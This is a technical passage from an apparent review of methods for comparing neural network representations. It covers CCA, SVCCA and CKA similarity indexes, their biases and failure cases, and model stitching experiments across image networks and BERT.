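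SVCCA agrees with CCA here only because s accounts for a tenth of the variance, which is enough for SVCCA to keep it. If the multiplier of the large neurons rises from 9.9 to 10, s drops below 1 per cent of the variance and SVCCA discards it. The score for Pair 2 then falls from 0.5 to 0, and the score for Pair 3 rises from 0.5 to 1, although the layers have hardly changed.

The right score depends on what the rest of the network does with the activations. The networks of Pair 2 can compute the same function despite a CKA of 0.012. If the next layer reads only s in one network of Pair 3 and only t in the other, their outputs can be unrelated despite a CKA of 0.988. Rescaling shows the same weakness, because it can change CKA without changing the network's output. In a ReLU network, dividing the activations of the large neurons by 3 and multiplying their outgoing weights by 3 changes CKA to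 0.5 for both pairs.

Kornblith and colleagues could fairly answer that training doesn't choose these scales at random. A direction's variance is therefore a reasonable guide to its importance, but an imperfect one. Csiszárik and colleagues connected two trained networks through a layer that could pass on only 4, 8 or 16 directions. The combined network performed better when they trained that layer on the task than when they chose the directions that best preserved the variance of the activations. Some lower-variance directions must therefore have been more useful to the network than some higher-variance ones.

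## What the similarity indexes found, and how far to trust their scores

The first results from these indexes were about how a single network trains. Raghu and colleagues saved copies of convolutional networks during training on CIFAR-10 and used SVCCA to compare each layer with its own final state. Layers settled roughly in order from input to output, except for those closest to the output. Freezing the layers one by one, starting from the input side, saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

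They also found that a layer uses few of its directions. They used SVCCA to compare networks trained from two different seeds and picked out 25 directions in a layer of 512 neurons. When they removed everything else, the network kept nearly all its accuracy without retraining. Keeping random neurons or the most active neurons worked as well only when they kept far more of them. Even 100 well-chosen neurons could not preserve the accuracy that 20 directions gave, because each useful direction was spread over several neurons.

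Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that wide networks trained from different seeds end up more alike than narrow ones. But CCA-based scores between seeds were often low, and it was unclear whether the networks differed or the indexes failed to measure their similarity.

### Finding the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues proposed that, given a layer in one network, a good similarity index should rate the layer at the same position as the most similar in a second network that differs only in seed. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 89.4 per cent, and counted how often each index identified the right layer. They repeated the test on ten transformers that translate English into German, reading the activations at four points in each of 12 sublayers.

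| Index | Convolutional networks, % correct | Transformers, % correct (range over four points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | not given |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
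| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |

The convolutional networks have nine layers besides the output, so guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time. PWCCA did no better than guessing, and mean CCA did much worse. Changing the share of variance that SVCCA keeps did not help. Linear CKA only adds a final division to linear HSIC, and that division raises accuracy from 22.2 to 99.3 per cent.

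A score well below chance suggests that something biased CCA towards the wrong layers, and width is a likely cause. For two unrelated layers, the expected mean squared CCA is about p₂/(n − 1), where p₂ is the width of the wider layer and n is the number of examples. The first layers of these networks produce 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 activations per image. If each counts as a neuron, 50,000 training images give a score of 0.33 by chance alone, and narrower layers give lower scores. In the transformers, every layer has the same width, so no layer has this advantage, and CCA did well. PWCCA even beat linear CKA at three of the four points. The well-known gap between CKA and the other indexes therefore applies to convolutional networks and does not establish that CKA is the better index everywhere.

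The test also assumes that layers at the same position are alike, so a pass cannot prove that they are. An index that compared only how many directions each layer uses would pass without comparing any features, provided that number changed steadily with depth and barely varied between seeds. Kornblith and colleagues fairly call the test a sanity check. CKA's score of 99.3 per cent shows that each layer has some stable property that sets it apart from its neighbours, and that CKA detects it, but not how much of the layer's content recurs.

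### Depth, width and training data

Kornblith and colleagues then used CKA to study architecture. They repeated the layers of a network two, four or eight times. Accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.8 per cent with doubling, then fell to 93.7 with four repeats and 91.3 with eight. In the deepest network, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that they contributed little. To check this, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each layer, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the classifiers support the CKA result without depending on CKA.

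CKA also matched layers across architectures. When the researchers made a network deeper, the new layers appeared to fit between the old ones. In a 62-layer ResNet, where each block adds its output to its input, activations taken after the addition resembled one another, while those inside the blocks did not.

CKA between networks trained from different seeds approached 1 as width grew, sooner in early layers than in late ones. Morcos and colleagues had also found that wider networks were more alike. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, datasets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, had similar early layers but different late ones. This held on the test images of either dataset. Similarity to untrained networks was much lower, so training produced at least part of the resemblance. The similarity of early layers across datasets fits Yosinski and colleagues' finding that lower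 layers transfer best, and adds a comparison of inner activations, which their experiment lacked.

Neyshabur and colleagues found near-zero CKA scores between networks trained from scratch, and a lack of batch normalisation was one possible explanation. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks with and without batch normalisation learn similar representations, which differ most at the last convolutional layer. The lack of batch normalisation is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, although the two studies used different architectures and datasets.

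Kornblith and colleagues looked for what the networks had in common by taking the principal components of one network's layer and measuring whether the other network's table of similarities acted on them in the same way. It did so only for the largest components. In the 64-neuron layer just before the output, the networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

That number makes the agreement less surprising. A network that separates ten classes with a linear output layer needs roughly that many directions, and all the networks trained on the same labels. High similarity near the output may therefore reflect the shared task more than a tendency to discover the same features independently. But class separation can't be the only explanation, because CKA scores computed within each class and then averaged were similar to those for all images together.

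### Why the layers match when the neurons don't

The same pair of layers can produce both these scores and the seemingly conflicting results of the matching studies, where hardly any single neurons or small groups in the middle layers had counterparts. Suppose two layers have 64 neurons each and share ten directions, each with variance 10. Each layer also has 54 directions with variance 1 that the other lacks, and each network mixes its directions across its neurons with its own random rotation.

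CKA squares the variances, so the shared part contributes 10 × 10² = 1,000 and the unshared part 54 × 1² = 54. The other indexes weight the same directions differently:

| Comparison of the two layers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1,000 / 1,054 | 0.95 |
| R² for predicting one layer from the other | 100 / 154 | 0.65 |
| Mean CCA | 10 / 64 | 0.16 |
| Typical size of a correlation between two neurons | √1,000 / 154 | 0.21 |

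CKA would rate these layers as nearly identical, while pairing their neurons would show little similarity and Wang and colleagues' method would show even less. Predicting a typical neuron from all the neurons in the other layer leaves an error of √0.35, or 0.59 of the length of its activation vector, so the neuron would fail their test at a tolerance of 0.5.

Both kinds of result can therefore be correct. Pairing neurons misses the shared features because they are rotated, and the CKA score barely reflects the unshared ones because it gives little weight to low-variance features. The example resembles the structure Kornblith and colleagues found in the layer before the output, but its variances are invented. Real networks may also differ by something less uniform than a random rotation, since some of their neurons do match.

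### One outlier can sink the score

CKA's reliance on large variances has a cost. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to the score when part of a dataset moves. Take a centred representation X and make a copy. In the copy, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs where they are, and shift all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between X and its copy approaches

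[ρ / (1 − ρ)] · [‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²] · √d

Here m is the mean activation vector of the inputs that were not moved, and the average is over all inputs x. The quantity d is the participation ratio, d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the principal components. It estimates how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. It equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance, and approaches 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance.

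The formula holds because, once the shift is large enough, the copy's table of similarities records little except which group each input belongs to. CKA then measures only how well that grouping matches the structure of X.

The extreme case is a single outlier. Because CKA centres the data, moving one input away from the rest is equivalent to moving all the others away from it, so ρ is 1/n. With 10,000 images, d = 25 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, the limit of CKA is 5/9,999, or about 0.0005. The score is close to zero even though the two layers agree on the other 9,999 images.

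The practical danger is smaller than the limit suggests. If the shift is in a direction that the layer doesn't otherwise use, the outlier has to move about 59 times the length of a typical activation vector before CKA drops to 0.5. With only 100 images, about six times the typical length is enough. Outliers do affect real comparisons, however. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that a few dominant images with shared characteristics caused the high similarity scores across large blocks of layers in high-capacity networks. Such images could also have raised the scores in the deep network where Kornblith and colleagues found redundant layers, although the linear classifiers there support their interpretation.

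A shift can also leave the network's function intact. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift, that layer receives exactly the same sums as before. If a flat boundary separates two groups of inputs, moving one group parallel to the boundary lowers CKA, but the same linear classifier still separates the groups with the same margin. Davari and colleagues also devised an optimisation procedure that greatly raises or lowers CKA with little change in what the networks do.

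Like Theiss and colleagues' small networks, these manipulations are deliberate constructions. They are only weak evidence about ordinary comparisons, because training doesn't normally optimize for misleading scores. Davari and colleagues point out that most networks train with a penalty on large weights, which biases activations towards small values. An easy safeguard would be to look for a few inputs with very long activation vectors and recompute the score without them.

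### Large losses of information that CKA misses

The opposite failure is a score that hardly changes when a layer loses something important. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested for both failures by checking whether an index responds to changes that affect what a representation can do and ignores those that don't.

Their first test used copies of BERT, a transformer language model, trained from different random seeds. PWCCA rated layer 7 in one network as further from layer 7 in another than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better, rating layer 7 as closer to its counterpart in the other network than to layer 4 or layer 10 in its own. This is a harder test than the one PWCCA passed on Kornblith and colleagues' transformers, where all the candidate matches for a layer came from the other network. An index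 can rank those candidates correctly even if it rates them all as very different from the layer being matched.

For the second test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They then trained linear classifiers on what remained to tell positive from negative film reviews, a task where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They counted the damage as detectable once an index gave a larger distance between the damaged and original layers than between layers from two different seeds.

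| Index | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Classifier accuracy, from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The formula for CKA explains its result. If only the k largest components remain, CKA between the damaged layer and the original is

√(λ₁² + … + λₖ²) / √(λ₁² + … + λₚ²)

If the variances of 768 components fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, keeping the largest 23 (3 per cent) retains only 52 per cent of the variance, but the CKA between the full and reduced representations is still 0.99. The normalised version of Procrustes, which doesn't square the variances, is 0.72.

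Ding and colleagues then replaced these two intuitive tests with benchmarks covering 30,480 examples. In each benchmark, they chose a reference representation and measured how much every other representation differed from it in some ability, such as the accuracy of a linear classifier or of the whole network on unfamiliar data. They then checked whether the representations that differed more in ability were also farther from the reference according to the index. CKA and the CCA-based indexes did poorly on some tasks, while the older Procrustes distance did consistently well. On one set of networks, no index predicted performance on unfamiliar data better than chance.

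This is a good argument against using CKA by default, but accuracy is an imperfect standard for judging similarity indexes. Two layers can both reach 80 per cent accuracy using different information, and it would be correct for an index to rate them as different. Ding and colleagues therefore expect correlations well below 1 on any one benchmark and recommend an index that does well on many.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

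Two layers can also agree because both preserve similarities that were already present in the data. The clearest case needs no training. Let X hold the inputs, and let a linear layer with h neurons multiply them by a matrix W of independent random weights with mean zero and variance 1/h. The layer's table of dot products is

(XW)(XW)ᵀ = X(WWᵀ)Xᵀ

As h grows, WWᵀ approaches the identity matrix, so the table approaches XXᵀ, the table for the raw inputs. A second layer with different random weights approaches the same table, so CKA between the two layers approaches 1 even though neither has learned anything.

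Cui and colleagues raised this objection in 2022. Their correction fits each layer's table K as a multiple of the input table K₀ plus a remainder,

K = αK₀ + R

and compares the remainders. It removes similarity that a layer merely inherits, but it can also remove too much. If two trained networks both keep some of the input's structure because it is useful, the corrected index gives them no credit for agreeing on it.

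Kornblith and colleagues found low similarity between trained and untrained networks. This is some evidence that trained networks don't resemble one another only because they all preserve the similarities between raw images, since they would then resemble untrained networks as well. How much the inputs contribute to a given score still has to be measured. Their contribution is probably largest in the early layers, which have changed the image least.

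The choice of inputs causes a related problem that subtracting the raw similarities may not fix. Two layers that respond to different things can have a CKA of 1 if those things always appear together in the test images, just as a ski detector and a snow detector can be correlated.

### Too few inputs for too many neurons

CKA can be close to 1 even on unrelated data if there are few inputs. Suppose two layers have p neurons each, and their activations on n inputs are all independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let K and L be their tables of dot products, without centring, which changes little.

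1. A diagonal entry of K is the dot product of an input's activations with themselves. It is a sum of p squares, so its average is p, and the average of its square is p² + 2p.
2. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products of independent numbers. Its average is 0, and the average of its square is p.
3. When one multiplies K and L entry by entry and adds up the results, the off-diagonal products average out to zero. The n diagonal products leave a total of about np².
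4. The sum of squared entries within either table is about n(p² + 2p) + n(n − 1)p = np(p + n + 1).

CKA is the first total divided by the second:

CKA ≈ np² / [np(p + n + 1)] = p / (n + p + 1) ≈ p / (n + p)

For 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, this gives 0.91 even though the layers are unrelated, and with 100,000 inputs it gives 0.01. The whole effect comes from the diagonals of the input-similarity matrices, since every input resembles itself in both layers.

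In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) quote an equivalent formula for layers of different widths. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 neurons with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 neurons. By the formula, the CKA score should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. The measured scores also rose with width, but those from a corrected version of CKA stayed near zero.

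The correction uses an unbiased estimate of HSIC that Song and colleagues derived in 2007, and Kornblith and colleagues recommended it in an updated version of their paper. It sets the diagonal of each table to zero and then adjusts the other entries:

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (1/(n − 2)) Σₗ Kᵢₗ − (1/(n − 2)) Σₖ Kₖⱼ + (1/((n − 1)(n − 2))) Σₖₗ Kₖₗ, for i ≠ j

HSIC is then estimated as

HSIC(K, L) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ / (n(n − 3))

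Substituting this into the usual formula for CKA cancels the factor n(n − 3):

debiased CKA = Σ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̃ᵢⱼ² · Σ L̃ᵢⱼ²)

The result can be slightly negative, as one would expect of an estimate whose true value is zero.

Murphy and colleagues showed that the bias can change a conclusion. They compared two image networks with brain recordings from people who had seen the same pictures, using 720 images for functional MRI. Ordinary CKA gave substantial scores, but these barely changed when the researchers shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. Debiased CKA fell to zero after shuffling. With the correct pairs, it gave small positive scores for MRI and none for magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head. It also reproduced a pattern found in earlier work, in which early visual areas correspond best to lower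 network layers and later areas to higher ones.

The bias should be smaller for most comparisons between artificial networks, because researchers can use far more images and the networks' neurons are correlated rather than independent. For correlated neurons, the derivation above gives a chance score of d/(n + d), where d is the participation ratio from Davari and colleagues' theorem. On 10,000 images, a layer with 98,304 activations per image would score 0.91 by chance if the activations were all independent, but only 0.005 if the layer effectively uses 50 dimensions.

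Bias may also have inflated the width effect, which Kornblith and colleagues measured on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. If wider layers also use more dimensions, the bias would raise their scores, which is also the direction of the reported effect. It probably doesn't explain scores close to 1, but repeating the experiment with the debiased version of the index would settle the question.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) gives a rough guide to how many images CKA needs. In its comparison of six image models, most versions of CKA levelled off at about ten images per ImageNet class, or 10,000 in total. The RBF version with a narrow kernel, which depends mostly on the closest inputs, needed more. Even at 30,000 images, it varied slightly more than linear CKA did at 10,000.

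Shuffling can also correct the scores of any index. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shuffles the pairings to estimate the scores chance would produce, then calibrates the observed score against them. It uses this method to test the claim that the representations of different models are converging. After calibration, most of the apparent convergence disappeared for indexes that summarise a layer's overall geometry. Agreement about which inputs are neighbours survived, even between models trained on different kinds of data, but agreement about the distances between those neighbours did not.

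### Following the steps of processing

In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) used neighbours to compare whole sequences of layers. They asked whether image models that end up with similar representations also pass through similar stages. They compared four large models that differ in design and training. ViT, a transformer, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, learned to classify labelled images. DINOv2 learned without labels, and iGPT learned to predict the next pixel.

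Their measure, information imbalance, finds each image's nearest neighbour in layer A and looks up how that neighbour ranks by distance in layer B:

Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A

N is the number of images, here 10,000. If A contains no information about B, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. If the nearest neighbours are the same, Δ is close to 0. Unlike CKA, Δ can differ between the two directions, so it can show that one layer contains information the other lacks.

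For most pairs of models, early layers were most similar to early layers, middle to middle, and late to late. This supports the assumption behind Kornblith and colleagues' layer test, even for networks that differ in much more than their random seed. iGPT was an exception. Its layers were all much alike, and a given layer of another model predicted each of them about equally well. They were generally closest to the early layers of other models. It would therefore make little sense to pick a "corresponding" layer in iGPT, or to fault an index for not finding one.

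The imbalance between two models can depend on which one is used to predict the other. DINOv2's late layers predicted ViT's with an imbalance of 0.4 or less, compared with about 0.6 in the other direction. Mahaut and Baroni traced part of the difference to simple visual properties. They grouped images by edge density, colour warmth and texture, then measured what share of each image's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same group. In early layers the share was above 48 per cent for every model, compared with 15.2 per cent expected by chance. It fell considerably in the late layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. A classifier can discard colour and texture once it has identified the object, whereas a model that predicts pixels still needs them.

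Semantic similarity, measured by the names people gave to the pictures, rose with depth in every model except iGPT, where it was weak throughout and peaked in the middle layers. ConvNeXt's representations changed irregularly from layer to layer, and classes that a linear classifier could identify from one layer were sometimes hard to identify from the next.

The effects of training objective, architecture, size and data are difficult to separate with four main models. Adding more models helped a little. DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, kept the match between similar depths at every size. Two ConvNeXt networks trained with other methods changed more smoothly than the original, so the original's irregularity doesn't come from the convolutional design alone.

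## Stitching experiments: can one network run on another's activations?

A similarity index depends only on the activations of two layers, not on what the rest of each network does with them. A stitching experiment feeds one network's activations into another and measures how well the combination works:

1. Train two networks, A and B, and freeze all their weights.
2. Cut both at a chosen layer. Keep the lower part of A (the source) and the upper part of B (the receiver).
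3. Join them with a small stitching layer that turns the source's activations into inputs for the receiver.
4. Train only the stitching layer, usually on B's task.
5. Compare the combined network's loss or accuracy on new inputs with B's own.

If A₁ is the lower part of A, B₂ the upper part of B and s the stitching layer, then

stitching penalty = min over s of L(B₂ ∘ s ∘ A₁) − L(B)

where L is the loss (for example, the error rate) and ∘ means that the output of the part on its right feeds the part on its left.

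The stitching layer must be too weak to solve the task itself. In convolutional networks it is typically a 1×1 convolution, which computes each output channel at each position in the image as a weighted sum of the source's channels at that position, plus a constant. With 64 channels on each side, it has only 4,160 parameters.

The transfer experiments also put new layers on top of frozen ones, but they trained every layer above the cut. The upper layers in AnB therefore learned to use A's features, whereas those in a stitched network have only learned to use B's. This difference matters because a large stack of trainable layers can make up for poor features. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, retrained the upper layers of a 164-layer ResNet above frozen lower layers and found that this method can fail to distinguish trained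 lower layers from random ones.

### The first stitched networks

Stitching began with Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They called two representations equivalent if some map turns one into the other, and noted that this definition is only meaningful if the map is simple. If a layer keeps all the information in the image, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the image and compute the other network's activations from it.

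Their receiver was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The lower layers came from three networks with a similar design: one trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of scene photographs) and one on both. They trained the stitching layer on ImageNet. The unmodified AlexNet's top prediction was wrong for 43 per cent of validation images.

| Stitched at | Error with ImageNet layers | Error with ImageNet and Places layers | Error with Places layers |
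|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| conv2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| conv3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| conv4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| conv5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Connecting the networks without a stitching layer gave an error rate above 99 per cent, as expected when the channels are in a different order. With a stitching layer, the first two layers were nearly interchangeable, whatever the training data. The fifth layer was less interchangeable, especially when it came from the Places network, but that combination still classified 35 per cent of images correctly on a task with 1,000 classes.

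Lenc and Vedaldi replaced everything up to conv4 with layers from another ImageNet network and lost only three percentage points of accuracy. Yet when Li and colleagues matched individual neurons between AlexNets that differed only in random seed, they found no counterpart for 92 per cent of those in conv4. The two results are compatible because a stitching layer can combine neurons and only has to preserve what the receiving network uses.

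### Networks trained in different ways

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. They first took pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and stitched them together at many depths. The architectures included ResNets of several widths and depths, a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. Stitching raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points. The result was similar when the two networks had trained on entirely separate images.

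They then varied the training method. They took lower layers from three 50-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet without labels (by SimCLR, SwAV and DINO) and stitched them into a ResNet trained with labels. The penalty was at most about 5 percentage points at any layer.

Changing the training labels hurt performance more, but mainly in the upper layers. One source network was trained only to tell animals from objects, and others were trained with 10, 50 or 100 per cent of their labels replaced at random. For every source network except the one with fully random labels, the first half of the layers worked about as well in a normal ten-class network as that network's own layers.

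Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric index such as CKA cannot. The lower layers of a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but not the reverse. The better networks could instead have learned features that the weaker ones could not use.

As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched untrained networks into trained ones. The penalty was low in early layers but high in deep ones, so the stitching layer was not simply learning the task in deep layers. A successful stitch near the input is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing, because an untrained network can also be stitched in there with a low penalty.

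### Matching the activations or matching the answers

Csiszárik and colleagues compared two ways of fitting the stitching layer. Direct matching uses linear regression, which has an exact solution, to predict B's activations from A's without regard to the task. Task-loss matching starts from that solution and trains the layer further so that the stitched network gives the right answers, or the same answers as B.

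They tested task-loss matching and direct matching on a ten-layer convolutional network and a 20-layer ResNet, each trained on CIFAR-10, and on InceptionV1 trained to recognise 40 attributes of faces in the CelebA dataset. Task-loss matching worked almost perfectly at most layers of the ResNet. Its worst result there, after the first convolution, kept 80 per cent of B's accuracy. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at others. Its regression treats errors of the same size alike, including those that push an image across the receiving network's boundary between two classes.

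For InceptionV1, the accuracies relative to B at three layers, from lower to higher, were:

| Source network and method | 3b | 4d | 5b |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, direct | 98.73% | 98.80% | 99.92% |
| CelebA, task loss | 99.86% | 99.91% | 100.08% |
| ImageNet, direct | 95.90% | 93.45% | 95.57% |
| ImageNet, task loss | 99.62% | 98.42% | 97.02% |

These figures overstate how well the stitching works, because most of the attributes are either common or rare, and always giving the more frequent answer scores 87.63 per cent on the same scale. The ImageNet network's layer 5b keeps about 76 per cent of B's advantage over that baseline with task-loss matching and 64 per cent with direct matching. That is still a good result for features learned on a different task.

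Li and colleagues had earlier tried to predict one network's neurons from another's, but got poor mappings above the second layer, possibly because training got stuck. Csiszárik and colleagues found the same risk when starting from random weights, and mostly avoided it by starting from the exact regression solution. When they forced 80 to 90 per cent of the stitching weights to zero, accuracy collapsed with direct matching, but task-loss matching still found a usable connection. Li and colleagues' poor fits above the second layer may therefore partly reflect how their mappings were trained, and partly the requirement that a mapping reproduce every neuron, whether or not it matters for the task.

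### Why stitching and CKA can disagree

In Pair 2, one layer has the neurons s and 3a, the other has s and 3b, and their CKA is 0.012. Suppose only s decides the label, so both networks ignore the large neuron. A stitching layer can pass s on unchanged and send zero in place of 3b:

(s, 3a) → (s, 0)

The receiver gets the correct s for every input and does not use the zero, so the penalty is exactly zero. CKA is still low because the large neurons are not shared. If the label also depended on b, stitching would do worse, because b cannot be computed as a weighted sum of s and 3a.

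In pair 3, CKA and stitching disagree in the opposite direction. The layers share only the large neuron, and CKA is 0.988, but stitching fails if the receiver reads only t. High alignment can still be informative under suitable conditions. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses the alignment of the two layers' similarity tables to bound the error after stitching.

Trained networks can also have low CKA similarity and still stitch together well. Bansal and colleagues compared a SimCLR network with one trained on labels, both on CIFAR-10. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but stitching never reduced accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a ResNet to itself with a layer that initially changed nothing, then trained that layer to lower CKA while keeping the network's answers correct. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially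 no loss of accuracy.

### The receiver can be right for the wrong reason

The main objection to stitching is that the trained layer may learn to produce whatever input makes B answer correctly, rather than translate A's representation into B's.

Suppose every cat in a dataset has both stripes and pointed ears. The source network detects only stripes, and the receiver identifies cats using a neuron for ears. The stitching layer can send the stripe signal to the ear neuron, and the receiver will then identify every cat even though the source doesn't detect ears.

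The problem is worst when the source has already sorted the images into classes. Suppose its activations for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 lie close to ten vectors c₁, …, c₁₀, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Now pick any ten activation vectors r₁, …, r₁₀ that the receiver assigns to the right classes. Some matrix M satisfies

Mcₖ = rₖ for every k

and stitching with M gives the right answers even if no real image would ever produce the vectors rₖ. A 1×1 convolution makes this harder, since it has to apply the same map at every position, but it does not rule it out.

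Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that late layers can be stitched into early ones. They trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, from every block of the source to every block of the receiver. Accuracy was high whenever the source layer was at least as deep as the receiver layer, relative to the length of each network, even when the two were at opposite ends. They had expected each layer to fit only one or two layers at a similar depth. Untrained networks mostly gave low accuracy, so the stitching layer was not generally powerful enough to produce high accuracy by itself.

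Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the stitching layer "hacks" the receiver by giving it activations it doesn't normally get. To check, they measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own, both for stitching layers trained on the task and for a layer trained to minimise that distance. The task-trained layers usually produced activations that were farther away, but by less than the researchers had predicted, and they called the test inconclusive. They also considered an alternative explanation, that late layers retain more detail about the image than people assume.

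Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, make it hard to argue that a successful stitch shows shared information. They successfully stitched together classifiers with very different biases, and networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data. They even stitched clustered random noise into networks trained on ImageNet or on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The noise contains no information about photographs or digits, but if its clusters correspond to the classes, it provides the ten vectors in the argument above.

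### Checking for unnatural activations

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 to test task-loss matching. They ran the test Kornblith and colleagues had used for CKA, which involves finding a layer's counterpart in a network with a different seed. They also ran an easier test, checking whether a layer is more similar to itself than to other layers of the same network.

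| Method | Finds itself, ResNet | Finds itself, transformer | Finds counterpart, ResNet | Finds counterpart, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Part of the failure in the first row comes from a ceiling effect. If a receiver works almost perfectly with six different layers, small random differences decide which one scores best. Task-loss matching is then useless for ranking the layers, but its finding that all six are compatible with the receiver can still be correct.

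The researchers' other result bears more directly on the hacking hypothesis. For each layer, they trained a detector to tell the receiver's normal activations from unusual ones. It could completely separate the task-trained stitched activations from normal ones, except in some cases where early layers were stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. In some layers, the activations drifted away from normal even when the layer was stitched to itself and the stitching layer initially changed nothing. With direct matching, the activations looked normal whenever the stitched network worked well.

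This is good evidence that task-loss training often does something other than translate, but unusual activations don't prove that the networks share nothing. In Pair 2, the stitched activations (s, 0) are easy to detect because the second neuron normally varies a lot, yet s is the feature the two networks share.

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, scored by the stitched network's accuracy. They tested it with Ding and colleagues' method, which compares an index's scores with differences in accuracy. Direct matching did consistently well across three datasets and both designs, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between 0.67 and 0.89. Procrustes distance, which did best in Ding and colleagues' tests, was inconsistent. In one test, its correlation was 0.93 for ResNets but undetectable for transformers on the same dataset.

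Direct matching has the opposite weakness, since it can fail on layers that a receiver could use. It also wouldn't solve the case of stripes and ears, because if the two always occur together, the stripe neuron is the best predictor of the ear neuron.

### Testing with images that look the same to the source

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address that case by changing the images used to train the stitching layer. For each training image x, they generate a new image x′ by adjusting random noise until the source's activations at the cut are almost the same as for x. They then train the stitching layer on these new images, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target, and test it on ordinary images.

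If both networks rely on the same properties of the image, the receiver responds to x′ much as it does to x, and training goes much as usual. If the source detects only stripes, x′ may have stripes and no ears. The receiver's ear neuron then doesn't respond, so the stitching layer no longer learns to connect stripes to it. The correct labels would not work as targets, because they don't depend on how the receiver responds to x′.

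The researchers fed activations from four sources into one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The sources were the same network, one with a different seed, one trained with SimCLR, and one trained on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. This last network performs barely above chance on ordinary images. Nevertheless, all four scored as highly similar to the receiving network in deep layers under standard stitching. With the new method, similarity fell off faster for each successive source, and for the pixel network it quickly dropped to chance.

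In another experiment, the images used to fit and test the stitching layer contained a pixel code for the class, which was absent from both networks' training data. Standard stitching and direct matching both exploited the code, and the new method greatly reduced this. Balogh and Jelasity had reported in 2023 that robust networks, which are trained on images altered to cause mistakes, were functionally similar to ordinary ones. The new method instead showed clear differences between the two, and more similarity among robust networks than in any other combination.

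These are the right cases to test, but the method is stricter than a test of whether two networks process photographs alike. The images x′ start as noise, and two networks may respond to them differently even if they use the same features on real photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true functional similarity to check against, and that they studied only image classifiers.

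### What a successful stitch still shows

A successful stitch shows that the source layer contains enough information for the receiver to do the task, and that a simple map can convert this information into a form the receiver can use. The two layers may still contain different individual features.

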